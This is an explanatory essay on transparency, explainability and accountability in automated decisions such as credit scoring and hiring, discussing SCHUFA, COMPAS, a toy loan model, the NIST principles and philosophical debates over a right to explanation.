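# Explainability and Transparency in Automated Decisions, and How They Can Be Verified

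## What transparency, explainability and accountability mean

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that a human official then signs. Banks use it to grant loans, employers to shortlist applicants, and judges in several American states to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The *operator* is the organisation that uses such a system and issues the explanations. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. An *auditor* is anyone other than the operator who checks the system or its explanations, such as a regulator or a journalist. Critics and lawmakers mainly ask operators for transparency, explainability and accountability. These are different things, and an operator can supply one without the others, though many writers use the words interchangeably.

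*Transparency* means that usable information about a system, its use and its makers is available to those with a reason to have it. *Explainability* means that a system, or those who run it, can give understandable reasons for its outputs. *Accountability* means that someone must answer to others for a decision and can face consequences for it.

The first two definitions are close to those of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) describes transparency as stakeholders receiving relevant information about a system. Their *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines explainability as the property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, and notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field.

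Accountability requires more than an explanation. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliamentary committee, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Some definitions are narrower. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, quoted in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), describes accountability as the need to explain and justify one's decisions and actions to the people one deals with. Under that definition, a lender that sends out a letter giving its reasons has met its obligation, even if nobody can do anything when the reasons are bad. Bovens's definition is more useful here because it includes the forum's power to judge.

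### How the three come apart

A published model can be unintelligible. Several companies let anyone download the full parameters of their language models, but reading those billions of numbers doesn't reveal why a model gave a particular answer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls all systems built on neural networks opaque both in practice and in principle. Opacity in principle is the stronger claim, but difficulty in practice is enough to show that disclosing a model is different from explaining it.

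An operator can also explain a model while keeping it secret. The German credit bureau SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, long kept its credit score formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation. In 2022, it released an online simulator that used seven steps and 1,800 combinations of answers to show how the main factors affect a score (Basic Thinking, 2022). People learned something about the reasons behind their scores, but because the formula stayed secret, they had to trust that the simulator matched it.

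SCHUFA went much further in March 2026, when it replaced its old base score with one that people can calculate themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. Twelve criteria carry points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999.

People still complained after SCHUFA's new scoring formula was made public. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), draws on cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. One person wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction, and had heard nothing by early May. Another wanted to correct the recorded age of an address and learned that this required an official certificate, which the customer would have to pay for. A third asked for a review and was told that the score was correct and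 could not be changed. Many wanted to know why their rating had dropped with the change of system when their finances had not changed. They could not find out from the new formula, because the old one was secret. The advice centres passed on especially striking cases, so the collection does not show how common such treatment is, but it is good evidence that requests can go unanswered even when the formula is public.

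Felzmann and colleagues, following the researcher Maranke Wieringa, point out that information about how a system works does not explain why its owner judged it good enough to use. Even a well-informed forum may therefore lack that explanation, and only an accountability relation obliges the owner, whether a person or an organisation, to give it.

### Transparency of what, to whom, and for what

An operator that simply calls its system "transparent" makes an incomplete claim. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, argue that transparency is always of some object X, for some audience A, for some purpose P. X is transparent when information about it is sufficiently available, accessible, understandable and relevant for A to achieve P.

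The new SCHUFA score is a good test of the formula. If X is the score, A the consumer and P preparing for a conversation at the bank, the published points serve that purpose rather well. If P is finding out why the bank refused a loan, they may not be enough, because the decision may be opaque even though the score is transparent. OLB's *Antworten auf Ihre Fragen zur SCHUFA*, a German bank's customer FAQ, states that SCHUFA makes no credit decisions and that the bank usually adds data SCHUFA does not have, such as income or assets.

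The conditions can fail separately. If nobody recorded which clerk overrode a score, that information is not available to anyone. If a civil society group asks for a risk model to assess its fairness and the owner declines, the information is available but not accessible. Hayes and colleagues also count findability as part of access, so a crucial fact in a footnote that no web search turns up is hardly accessible. They distinguish transparency from openness, which is an attitude of the discloser. Edward Snowden's leaks made the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes more transparent, although the agency itself was not open. An organisation can also be entirely open without being transparent, if outsiders cannot understand the documents it shares.

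Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, extend this idea by replacing the purpose with a set of questions. In hiring, a rejected candidate wants to know why, a recruiter wants to know how the scores were produced, and an auditor wants to know whether all candidates were treated equally. Each role's rights and duties determine which questions are legitimate, and a system is transparent to a role to the degree that its structure can settle those questions. They quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see the factors the operator used.

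Their account implies that if a decision process never contained the information needed to answer a question, no explanation of the process can answer it truthfully. An explanation method will still produce something, and people may find it satisfying. Brännström and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the recipient understands the answer, which is a reasonable way to start but leaves much of the problem unsolved. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) quotes a fuller list of requirements from earlier work on accountability, under which information should be relevant to the accountability relationship, accurate and complete, proportionate, and comprehensible to the forum.

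### Where opacity comes from

Hayes and colleagues distinguish three sources of opacity. One is secrecy, where owners withhold information to protect intellectual property or to stop people gaming the system. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants and prisoners on their likelihood of reoffending. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, notes that the company behind it treats the calculations as trade secrets and does not disclose them for audit, although judges may use the scores in sentencing.

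Another source of opacity is lack of expertise. Most people cannot read code or statistics, so a model that is obvious to its developers remains opaque to the people it affects. The last source is complexity, because some machine-learning models involve so many interdependent values that even specialists cannot follow them. Walmsley explains that programs humans write rule by rule do not have this problem, because someone could always inspect the code and derive the output. In machine learning, the computer works out its own rules from data and searches for patterns that people had not noticed.

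Disclosure removes secrecy, and translation into plain language, or an expert acting on the decision subject's behalf, can make up for missing expertise. Neither remedy resolves complexity, so the operator must either use a simpler model or approximate what the complex one does. Real cases combine all three problems. SCHUFA says it could open up its score because it had first cut the number of scores and criteria, which suggests that publishing the older system unchanged would have ended the secrecy but left people confused.

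Walmsley proposes *contestability* as a fallback for systems whose inner workings nobody can make clear. Contestability is the ability of a person subject to a decision to show that it was wrong and have it reversed. The idea has some merit, since people noticed that Amazon's experimental recruitment tool penalised CVs with words relating to women, and the company scrapped it. But a bias across thousands of CVs is easier to spot than an error in one's own case, and a person who doesn't know what counted against them may not know what to contest.

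### A small loan model

A toy example makes it easier to see what different explanations offer. Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows:

Score = 2 × income (in units of 10,000 euros) − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

The lender approves the loan if the score is 8 or more. One applicant earns 35,000 euros, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for two years. The score is 7 − 3 + 2 = 6, so the lender refuses.

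The toy model is small but reasonably realistic. HIIG's *Human in the Loop Praxisbericht Kreditvergabe* (2025), a report on lending practice from a Berlin research institute, found that rule-based systems still dominate credit decisions, with human experts handling complex, risky or unclear cases. Two of the model's three inputs also closely resemble inputs to the new German SCHUFA score. SCHUFA awards no points during the first seven months at an address, 63 in the tenth year and the full 94 from twenty years. For payment history, it awards 264 points to people with no default on record and 100 to those who have just settled one, and it calculates no score while a default is outstanding. The toy model is cruder, because one missed payment subtracts as many points as three years at an address or 15,000 euros of income would add.

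This is an *interpretable model*, meaning it is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches an output. The lender could give the applicant the formula to redo the sum. A *feature attribution* is a list of numbers showing how much each input contributed to one output. Here it would be +7 for income, −3 for the missed payment and +2 for time at the address, if the method counts from zero. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, the lender could tell the applicant that without the missed payment, the score would have been 9 and the application would have been approved.

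Attributions and counterfactuals like these are *local explanations*, which concern one decision or the model's behaviour for very similar cases. Operators use them mostly when the model is too complex to hand over. They are then usually *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces from a finished model.

Other counterfactuals are also true for this applicant. An income of 45,000 euros would have brought the score to exactly 8, and so would four years at the address. Which counterfactual is useful depends on whether the record of the missed payment is correct. If the payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant should contest the decision. If the record is correct, the applicant needs *recourse*, the ability to get a better decision later by changing one's own circumstances. Here, staying at the address for two more years would be enough, other things equal.

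### The NIST principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what the US standards body NIST expects of a system that explains itself:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
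- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues treat explanation, meaningfulness and explanation accuracy as separate principles, which is valuable because an explanation can satisfy the first two and still be false. For example, a lender that blames every refusal on "insufficient income" gives applicants an explanation they can understand, but it may not be the reason the model refused them. Only explanation accuracy requires the explanation to be true. Researchers more often call this property *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed.

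Faithfulness is also separate from the accuracy of the decision. The lender could be right that the applicant with a score of 6 would default, yet give a false reason for the refusal. It could also describe its calculation exactly even though the calculation predicts default badly. When NIST published the principles in 2021, researchers had standard measures for the accuracy of decisions but were still developing them for explanations. Faithfulness can also conflict with ease of understanding, since a full and faithful account of a complex model may be useless to a layperson.

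Knowledge limits are easy to overlook in credit decisions. For example, an applicant who arrived from abroad last month has no missed payments on file, and a loan model might treat that lack of credit history as a good credit history. A system that followed the knowledge limits principle would flag the case for human review.

### Five claims inside an explanation

The NIST principles concern the system and its explanations. A refused applicant is dealing with an operator too, and the operator chooses what to disclose. When a lender explains a refusal, it implicitly makes five claims, any of which can be false while the others hold:

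1. **This model made the decision.** The lender might send the applicant the formula above although a fraud filter, a newer model or a clerk had turned the application down.
2. **It used these data.** The file might contain someone else's missed payment, or the system might have drawn on an input that the lender does not mention, such as a postcode.
3. **The explanation matches what the model did.** If the lender writes that it requires an income of 40,000 euros, the explanation is unfaithful, because the formula has no such threshold.
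4. **It was not selected to mislead.** The lender might mention only that two more years at the address would have been enough. That is true, and it steers the applicant away from checking whether the missed payment was real.
5. **The recipient can understand and use it.** "Your score was 6 and we require 8" is correct and gives the applicant nothing to act on.

Whether someone can check these claims depends on what they can see. With *query access*, an auditor sees only inputs, outputs and the explanations given. With *model access*, an auditor can also see the parameters, code, training data or internal records. The refused applicant usually starts with less than either, having only one set of inputs, one output and one letter.

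## Whether people are owed an explanation of automated decisions

The lender in the toy example refused someone a loan, but that alone does not oblige it to explain why. People often turn each other down without giving reasons, for instance when they hire one plumber rather than another. Anyone who defends a right to explanation has to show why banks, employers and public offices are different. This is a moral question that current law does not settle.

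Many organisations accepted that people are owed an explanation before philosophers had said much about why they might be. Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum all endorse some principle that AI should be explicable, as Robbins, a critic of such principles, observes. But explanations can be good to have without anyone having a right to them. Taylor (2023) points out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that people have such a right only if the reasons for providing explanations are strong enough to justify the burden. Most of the dispute is about how heavy that burden is, and whether something other than an explanation would serve people better.

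### The argument from self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a detailed case for the right in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

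Vredenburgh's answer rests on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. This is the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life so as to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account when they make mistakes. The argument runs as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they are subject to a hierarchical institution that they cannot realistically avoid.
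2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Operators can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
5. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

The argument covers only unavoidable institutions, so it does not apply to the plumber, who can find other customers. Someone who needs credit or a job cannot avoid banks and employers altogether. The argument is not specific to computers. Vredenburgh begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero is arrested and eventually executed without learning the charge, and argues that a bureaucracy can be as opaque as an algorithm.

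Vredenburgh has in mind two kinds of explanation, which differ from most of what explanation software produces. A *rule-based normative explanation* states the relevant rules and the main reasons for them. The toy lender would say that it scores income, missed payments and time at the current address because it believes they predict repayment. A *rule-based causal explanation* states the rules and what generally brings about the outcomes they reward, such as what helps people repay their loans. Vredenburgh wants people to learn how to become better borrowers, partly because this discourages them from gaming the score. A counterfactual, such as telling the applicant that four years at the address would have been enough, instead explains how to pass the lender's test.

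It is less obvious that people need an explanation when they could have evidence of unfairness instead. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though nobody had explained the rejections.

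Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that they lost a job because of their credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use of them is doubtful. They need to know the employer's reason before they can object to it.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a right to an explanation is in most cases superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right grounded in public reason (roughly, the idea that citizens must be able to accept the reasons behind public power), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system.

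Each complaint fits some cases. If a competent human will redo any refused application from scratch, an explanation of the first decision adds little. If a model is complex enough, there may be no explanation that is both true and understandable. And discrimination is easier to detect from statistics on thousands of decisions than from thousands of individual explanations.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to justify a right to one. This is unconvincing, because rarity matters less when nobody knows in advance who will need the protection. Most defendants might get the same verdict without a lawyer, but that is a poor reason to deny lawyers to all of them. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment has no reason to check for it until told that missed payments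 counted. The objection is stronger if it is about cost, since a refused phone contract, unlike a prison sentence, is not serious enough to justify an expensive safeguard for everyone.

### What the explanations would cost

Vredenburgh recognises that a simple explanation may omit what mattered, while a complete one may be usable only by people who can afford an expert. The operator could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but this would be expensive and require a lot of information about people.

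The toy model shows why tailoring needs so much information. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 45,000 euros would have brought the score to 8. But if the better-paid job is in another city, the applicant will have to move, and the years at the current address will fall to zero. The score will then be 9 − 3 + 0 = 6, the same as before. To give useful advice, the lender would need to know about the applicant's career plans. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) call this kind of tension an "autonomy paradox". Explanations meant to give people more control may require operators to learn more about their lives, which can itself be harmful.

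Vredenburgh's solution is to require operators to give people only a high-level description of the relevant rules, and to provide decision subjects with free help from experts and advocates. Caseworkers have long given this kind of help in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, claimants received notices that they had failed to cooperate, but they no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh also argues that the burden on operators must be tolerable because similar duties already exist. For example, British guidance on workplace discipline calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action.

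People sometimes need to know only the general rule a system applied to correct its mistakes. The Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. People with seasonal or irregular work therefore appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and the system sent them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without detailed information about their own case.

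But the Robodebt rule was simple, and the error was in the rule. When a model is complex, a high-level rule only approximates it, and the approximation may fail for the unusual applicant who most needs an explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that simplified accounts can give people an illusion of understanding. She argues that an institution distributing serious harms, or things to which people are entitled, should not use a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. Where it distributes benefits, a rougher explanation may do. The right to explanation therefore sometimes becomes a ban on a system, which demands much more of an institution than publishing a summary of the rules.

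Taylor worries instead that the necessary explanations may not exist. One can partly explain an event by naming a *difference maker*, a factor without which it would not have happened. The missed payment is a difference maker in the toy example. But suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant may want to know whether loan history matters because it is a sign of responsible borrowing or is merely correlated with affluence, which would make the decision less fair. This is a request for a reason, and Taylor doubts that an automated system has any. She compares it to asking a cloud to explain why it rained. In sufficiently complex systems, even difference makers may not be reliably available.

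The point about reasons is a stronger objection to asking the model for an explanation than to asking the operator. The lender in the toy example chose to count missed payments and can say why. Taylor notes that companies often keep their reasons secret too, but a law could require them to disclose those reasons. The case is harder when a model learns its criteria from data, because the lender's only honest reason for using a criterion may be that it predicts default. That reason is still informative, since the applicant can ask whether the criterion predicts default only by identifying people who are poor.

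### The argument from legitimate power

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the person about whom an institution decides. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that operators owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. The argument has four premises:

1. Operators use computational systems to exercise power, meaning that they can shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without those people being able to do the same to them.
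2. Barring some overwhelming need, power is permissible only if the powerful follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it.
3. Power meets these standards only if members of the political community can tell that it does.
4. They can tell only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the role of any computational tools.

Operators must therefore be able to explain how they decide. They need not explain every decision, as long as they could if someone with a claim to an explanation asked. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to use the explanation to judge whether the operator has followed the rules.

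Lazar supports the third premise, which is the most original, with the example of a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. You have no way to know whether the constable was really appointed, and Lazar argues that you therefore have no reason to obey. On this view, secret authority is hardly authority. You might reply that the constable does have authority and merely lacks proof of it. Even then, the town has good reason to keep records, since otherwise anyone could claim to be a constable.

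One objection is that good results matter more than explanations. Most patients would choose a poorly understood treatment over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine has safeguards that are often missing elsewhere. Doctors can test a treatment in randomised trials, and in a good health system they share their patients' goals and have earned their trust. A system that predicts how people will behave may not have been tested this way, and its operator's interests may conflict with those of the people it assesses.

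Another objection is that people who know how a system works will game it. Lazar suggests that operators could explain such systems to the community's representatives in a secure setting, much as an army might explain its use of AI to civilian overseers. This is sensible, but it shows that the argument guarantees little to an individual. The toy lender might meet its duty to the community by showing its formula to a regulator in private, while telling the refused applicant nothing beyond the refusal.

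The argument is also weaker for private companies. Lazar distinguishes between power that others exercise in our name, on our behalf and by our leave. Governments act in our name. Online platforms often act on our behalf when they enforce copyright law or police hate speech, so Lazar would hold them to much the same standards as a public agency. An ordinary lender or employer acts by our leave. It must be able to show that it has permission to operate, but the full procedural standards may not apply, so Lazar's argument has least force for loans and jobs, which are among the main examples in this debate.

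### The argument from trust and consent

Private companies are the focus of Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. Companies generally need people's informed consent before they process personal data. But a company that uses machine learning often cannot say in advance everything it will do with the data, because it may later use them for other purposes and in unpredictable ways. Kim and Routledge conclude that a single agreement at the start cannot amount to full informed consent:

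1. Consent to such uses is incomplete unless people also have some assurance that they can trust the company.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards gives that assurance in a way that nothing else does.
3. Therefore, a right to explanations after the fact helps to complete informed consent.

They derive two rights from this. People whom a system has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial explanation* of what happened and why. People who have suffered no harm still have a right to an *updating explanation*, such as an account of how a job search site has used their data since they signed up.

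Kim and Routledge illustrate the remedial kind with the case of Jamie Hansson and her husband David, who both applied for the Apple Card in 2019. They filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher, but his credit limit was twenty times hers. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, later stated that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. This general assurance about all applicants did not explain what had produced Jamie Hansson's limit. It also did not rule out discrimination, because a model can discriminate by gender without using gender as an input.

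The second premise is too strong. A company could also earn trust by submitting to independent inspections or by paying compensation when it makes mistakes. Explanations may be useful alongside these measures, but it is hard to see why only explanations could earn trust. A false explanation may also win people's trust as well as a true one, so trust is justified only if someone can check what the company says.

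Kim and Routledge concede that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis when consent is unnecessary. A tax office does not need your consent to assess you, so Lazar's argument gives you a much stronger claim to an explanation from it than theirs does. Consent is also questionable where people have no real alternative. Lazar makes this point about digital platforms, and it applies equally to someone who needs a loan when every bank demands the same data.

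Other philosophers base the right to an explanation more closely on the decision itself. *Explanation and agency* (2022) derives it from a more general right, which people have whenever others make choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that opaque systems can lead decision-makers to violate duties of consideration that they owe to the people concerned. On this view, a lender does wrong when it decides on an application without giving it proper consideration, and explaining the decision afterwards does not undo that wrong.

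### The double standard

Human decision-makers are often opaque too. A loan officer may sincerely believe they refused an applicant because of a low income when the real reason was that they disliked the applicant's manner. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for transparency apply a stricter standard to machines than to people. If we accept human decisions that nobody can fully explain, it seems inconsistent to reject a machine's decisions because they can't be fully explained. Karlan and Kugelberg add that supporters of a right to explanation single out some automated decisions while asking for less justification in similar areas of science policy.

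One reply is that the same standard applies to human and automated decisions. Lazar argues that institutions can explain their decisions without examining anyone's private thoughts. They can state which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide. Operators can answer the same questions about software. This reply works for those questions, but it does not help an applicant who was rejected because their manner annoyed the loan officer, since the official record will give a respectable reason.

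Others defend a double standard. Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think automated systems should be more transparent than people. Vredenburgh argues on practical grounds for being at least as strict with algorithms as with people, because explanations of algorithms are easier to produce. That is a good reason only if the explanations are faithful. A better reason is that auditors can check machines more thoroughly than people. An auditor can run the same application through a model twice, changing only the applicant's gender. A human who saw both applications would remember the first and might guess the purpose of the test.

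Scale is another reason for strictness. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS, the secret risk score used in American courts, can influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once, which no individual could previously do without going through the legislature or the courts. If 500 loan officers each have their own prejudices, an applicant whom one officer unfairly rejects can try another branch, but if all 500 branches use the same flawed model, an applicant it wrongly rejects will fail at every one. This supports a stricter standard for centralised decisions whoever makes them, since 500 clerks who followed the same bad rulebook would cause the same problem. Automation matters here mainly because it makes decisions easier to centralise.

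Equal treatment could also mean demanding more of people. Taylor warns that a serious right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. She does not think this refutes the case for the right, since the old level of scrutiny may have been too low, but it means that supporters need a very strong case.

### Decisions with criteria that nobody can list in advance

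Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, accept that self-advocacy matters and deny that it can support a general right. Their objection concerns decisions in which the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way:

1. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone can check it independently.
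2. In open-ended decisions, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy.
3. Requiring explanations that meet both conditions would therefore make such decisions systematically worse.
4. So the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right to them.

A hiring decision shows how the conflict could arise. Suppose the managers of a small company want to hire a head of customer support. Before the interviews, they decide to give candidates one point for each year of experience and two for each language. Ana and Ben both speak two languages, but Ana has eight years of experience and Ben has three, so she scores 12 and he scores 7. In his interview, Ben says he rewrote a confusing invoice in his last job, and most customers then stopped ringing to complain about it. The managers realise that they want someone who prevents complaints, which they hadn't thought of when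 they set the points. They hire Ben, and Ana asks why.

The managers could have kept to their list and hired Ana. Anyone could then have checked the explanation by adding up the points, but if the managers are right about the job, they would have hired the weaker candidate. Having hired Ben, they can tell Ana that he was better at preventing complaints. She cannot verify this, because the criterion did not exist when she applied and nobody scored her on it. It may not even be their real reason. Perhaps they simply liked Ben and found a respectable reason afterwards, without realising it. They could instead cite something on the list that Ana can check, such as Ben's two languages, but she also speaks two, so that is obviously not why they chose him.

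Cordasco and Véliz hold that AI systems involve a similar trade-off. A model trained on past applications might learn that a certain way of describing one's work predicts success. Restricting the model to a fixed list of criteria would make its decisions easier to check, but the company would lose whatever else the model had learned. If the company leaves the model unrestricted, it may be able to offer only a rough summary of how the model decides. In a related criticism, Robbins says that explicability principles assume someone already has a list of acceptable considerations.

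The argument does not apply to the toy lender, which fixed its criteria in advance and could print the formula on every refusal letter without making any decision less accurate. A right to explanation could still cover many decisions of that kind. Vredenburgh is more cautious about hiring. US credit law requires lenders to explain every adverse decision, whereas employers must give a justification under discrimination law once there is evidence of unfairness. She thinks the difference in stakes can justify this. In an interview with Stanford, she suggested that an employer might owe rejected applicants only "some broad strokes".

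It is also hard to know how much accuracy is at stake. The company will see how Ben performs but never how Ana would have performed, so its belief that the new criterion led to a better hire is about as hard to verify as its explanation. This matters because discretion can also let in prejudice. A manager who says the right criterion emerged during the interview may have discovered something about the job, or may prefer people who resemble the existing staff.

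The company could reduce the conflict with some extra work. Once the managers noticed the new criterion, they could record it with the date and ask Ana and the other candidates about it. Ana could then check that everyone had faced the same question, but she still could not be sure that the criterion was the managers' real motive. So the argument works against a demand for full verification, but not against a requirement to keep records.

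Cordasco and Véliz hold that operators can still owe people explanations of open-ended decisions on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. If an employer rejected every candidate over fifty, for example, fairness would give those candidates a claim to an explanation, even though self-advocacy alone would not.

### Justifications and outcomes

If true explanations are hard to get, one alternative is to ask whether the decision was justified. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that explainability should have a more modest role. They note that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model they describe, and that critics dismiss the results as rationalisations. A justification avoids this problem because it need not describe the model. A lender might justify a refusal by showing that most people with the applicant's income and payment history had defaulted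 on similar loans.

A bad decision process can produce a decision that has a good justification. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of a foreign surname, and the applicant's income is also too low. The lender can justify the refusal by pointing to the income, and the discrimination stays hidden. Lazar objects to relying on justification alone because it doesn't show how the powerful reached the decision or whether they had the authority to make it. Justifications are more useful when only the result matters, as may be the case in choosing a medical treatment.

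Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes. On this view, if a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist results, that is enough to justify acting without first finding out why it does so. Outcome data are good at revealing such patterns, even when the model is completely opaque, but much worse at revealing isolated errors. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications and refuses ten people because their files contain someone else's missed payments. Its approval and default rates will look normal and won't identify the ten. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all the goals people hoped explanations would achieve, such as protecting individual autonomy.

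*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes may have a reason to want explanations. In high-stakes settings, a human usually makes the final decision, and people are bad at judging when to follow a machine. A more accurate system therefore may not lead to better decisions, though critics of explainability often assume it will. Buijsman cites an experiment in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those helped by an AI system that was right 86% of the time were right only 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help. When participants with help disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

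People can also trust a system too much. In another study that Buijsman describes, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI assistance. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman adds that when a decision process goes wrong, people usually need an explanation of the failure to know what to change.

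These experiments show that accuracy alone does not guarantee good decisions, but they do not show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman acknowledges that current explanations of AI systems typically do not. He also questions how much accuracy operators would lose by using more explainable models, since several studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Those findings are encouraging for ordinary prediction tasks, but they do not settle the dispute about open-ended decisions, because researchers can measure accuracy only where they agree on the right answers.

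Buijsman would require an explanation of the decision, but not necessarily of the AI system. People should give opaque systems supporting roles instead of using them to make recommendations that a human merely checks. For example, a loan officer could apply the toy formula by hand while an opaque model flagged documents that might be forged. If the officer examined a flagged payslip and found it genuine, the flag would play no part in the decision, and the refusal letter could explain the decision completely and truthfully without mentioning the model. This works only if the officer actually examines the payslip, but the recruiters in the study put in less effort as their AI system became more accurate.

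## What an explanation must do to make someone accountable

A lender can explain a refusal truthfully and still not be held accountable for it, because the other parts of accountability can fail even when the explanation is good.

### From explanation to consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) divides accountability into three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgment, which may have consequences. Explanations belong to the first stage. Accountability can still fail even if the toy lender sends the refused applicant a perfect letter, with the formula, the three inputs it used and the resulting score of 6.

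Even the first stage is incomplete, because the letter states the rule without justifying it. The applicant can see that one missed payment cancels out three years at an address, but not why it should. Bovens also requires the actor to have some obligation, formal or informal, to give an account. A lender that publishes its formula voluntarily can stop when the questions become difficult.

Questioning requires someone who knows what to ask and someone who has to reply. The consumer who wrote to SCHUFA in April had heard nothing by May, even though the formula was public. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) stress the need for a capable questioner in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

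A forum needs a standard to pass judgment. An ombudsman may think the lender puts too much weight on how long an applicant has lived at an address, but if no rule or accepted practice limits that weight, the lender can simply disagree.

Bovens counts possible consequences as part of accountability because they distinguish it from just providing information. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their findings, so they rely on parliament to pressure a minister. The refused applicant has even less power, since the lender loses little if one person complains or goes elsewhere. Individuals therefore usually need support from a court, a regulator or a newspaper.

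Explainability also depends on accountability. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that demands for transparency and explainability have little effect unless someone can hold operators to account for ignoring them. For example, a lender has little reason to improve its vague letters if it faces no penalty for sending them.

### Explaining a system and justifying it

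In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. The toy applicant, for instance, knows how the formula works but has no say in it. Ananny and Crawford set out ten limits of transparency and ask whether opening a "black box" would ever be enough.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that accountability requires operators to justify their choices, and that explanations matter only as far as they help with this. They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash and asks why it happened. An investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel and the molecules of the crash barrier. The report may be accurate, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off a car that Ford had serviced the month before.

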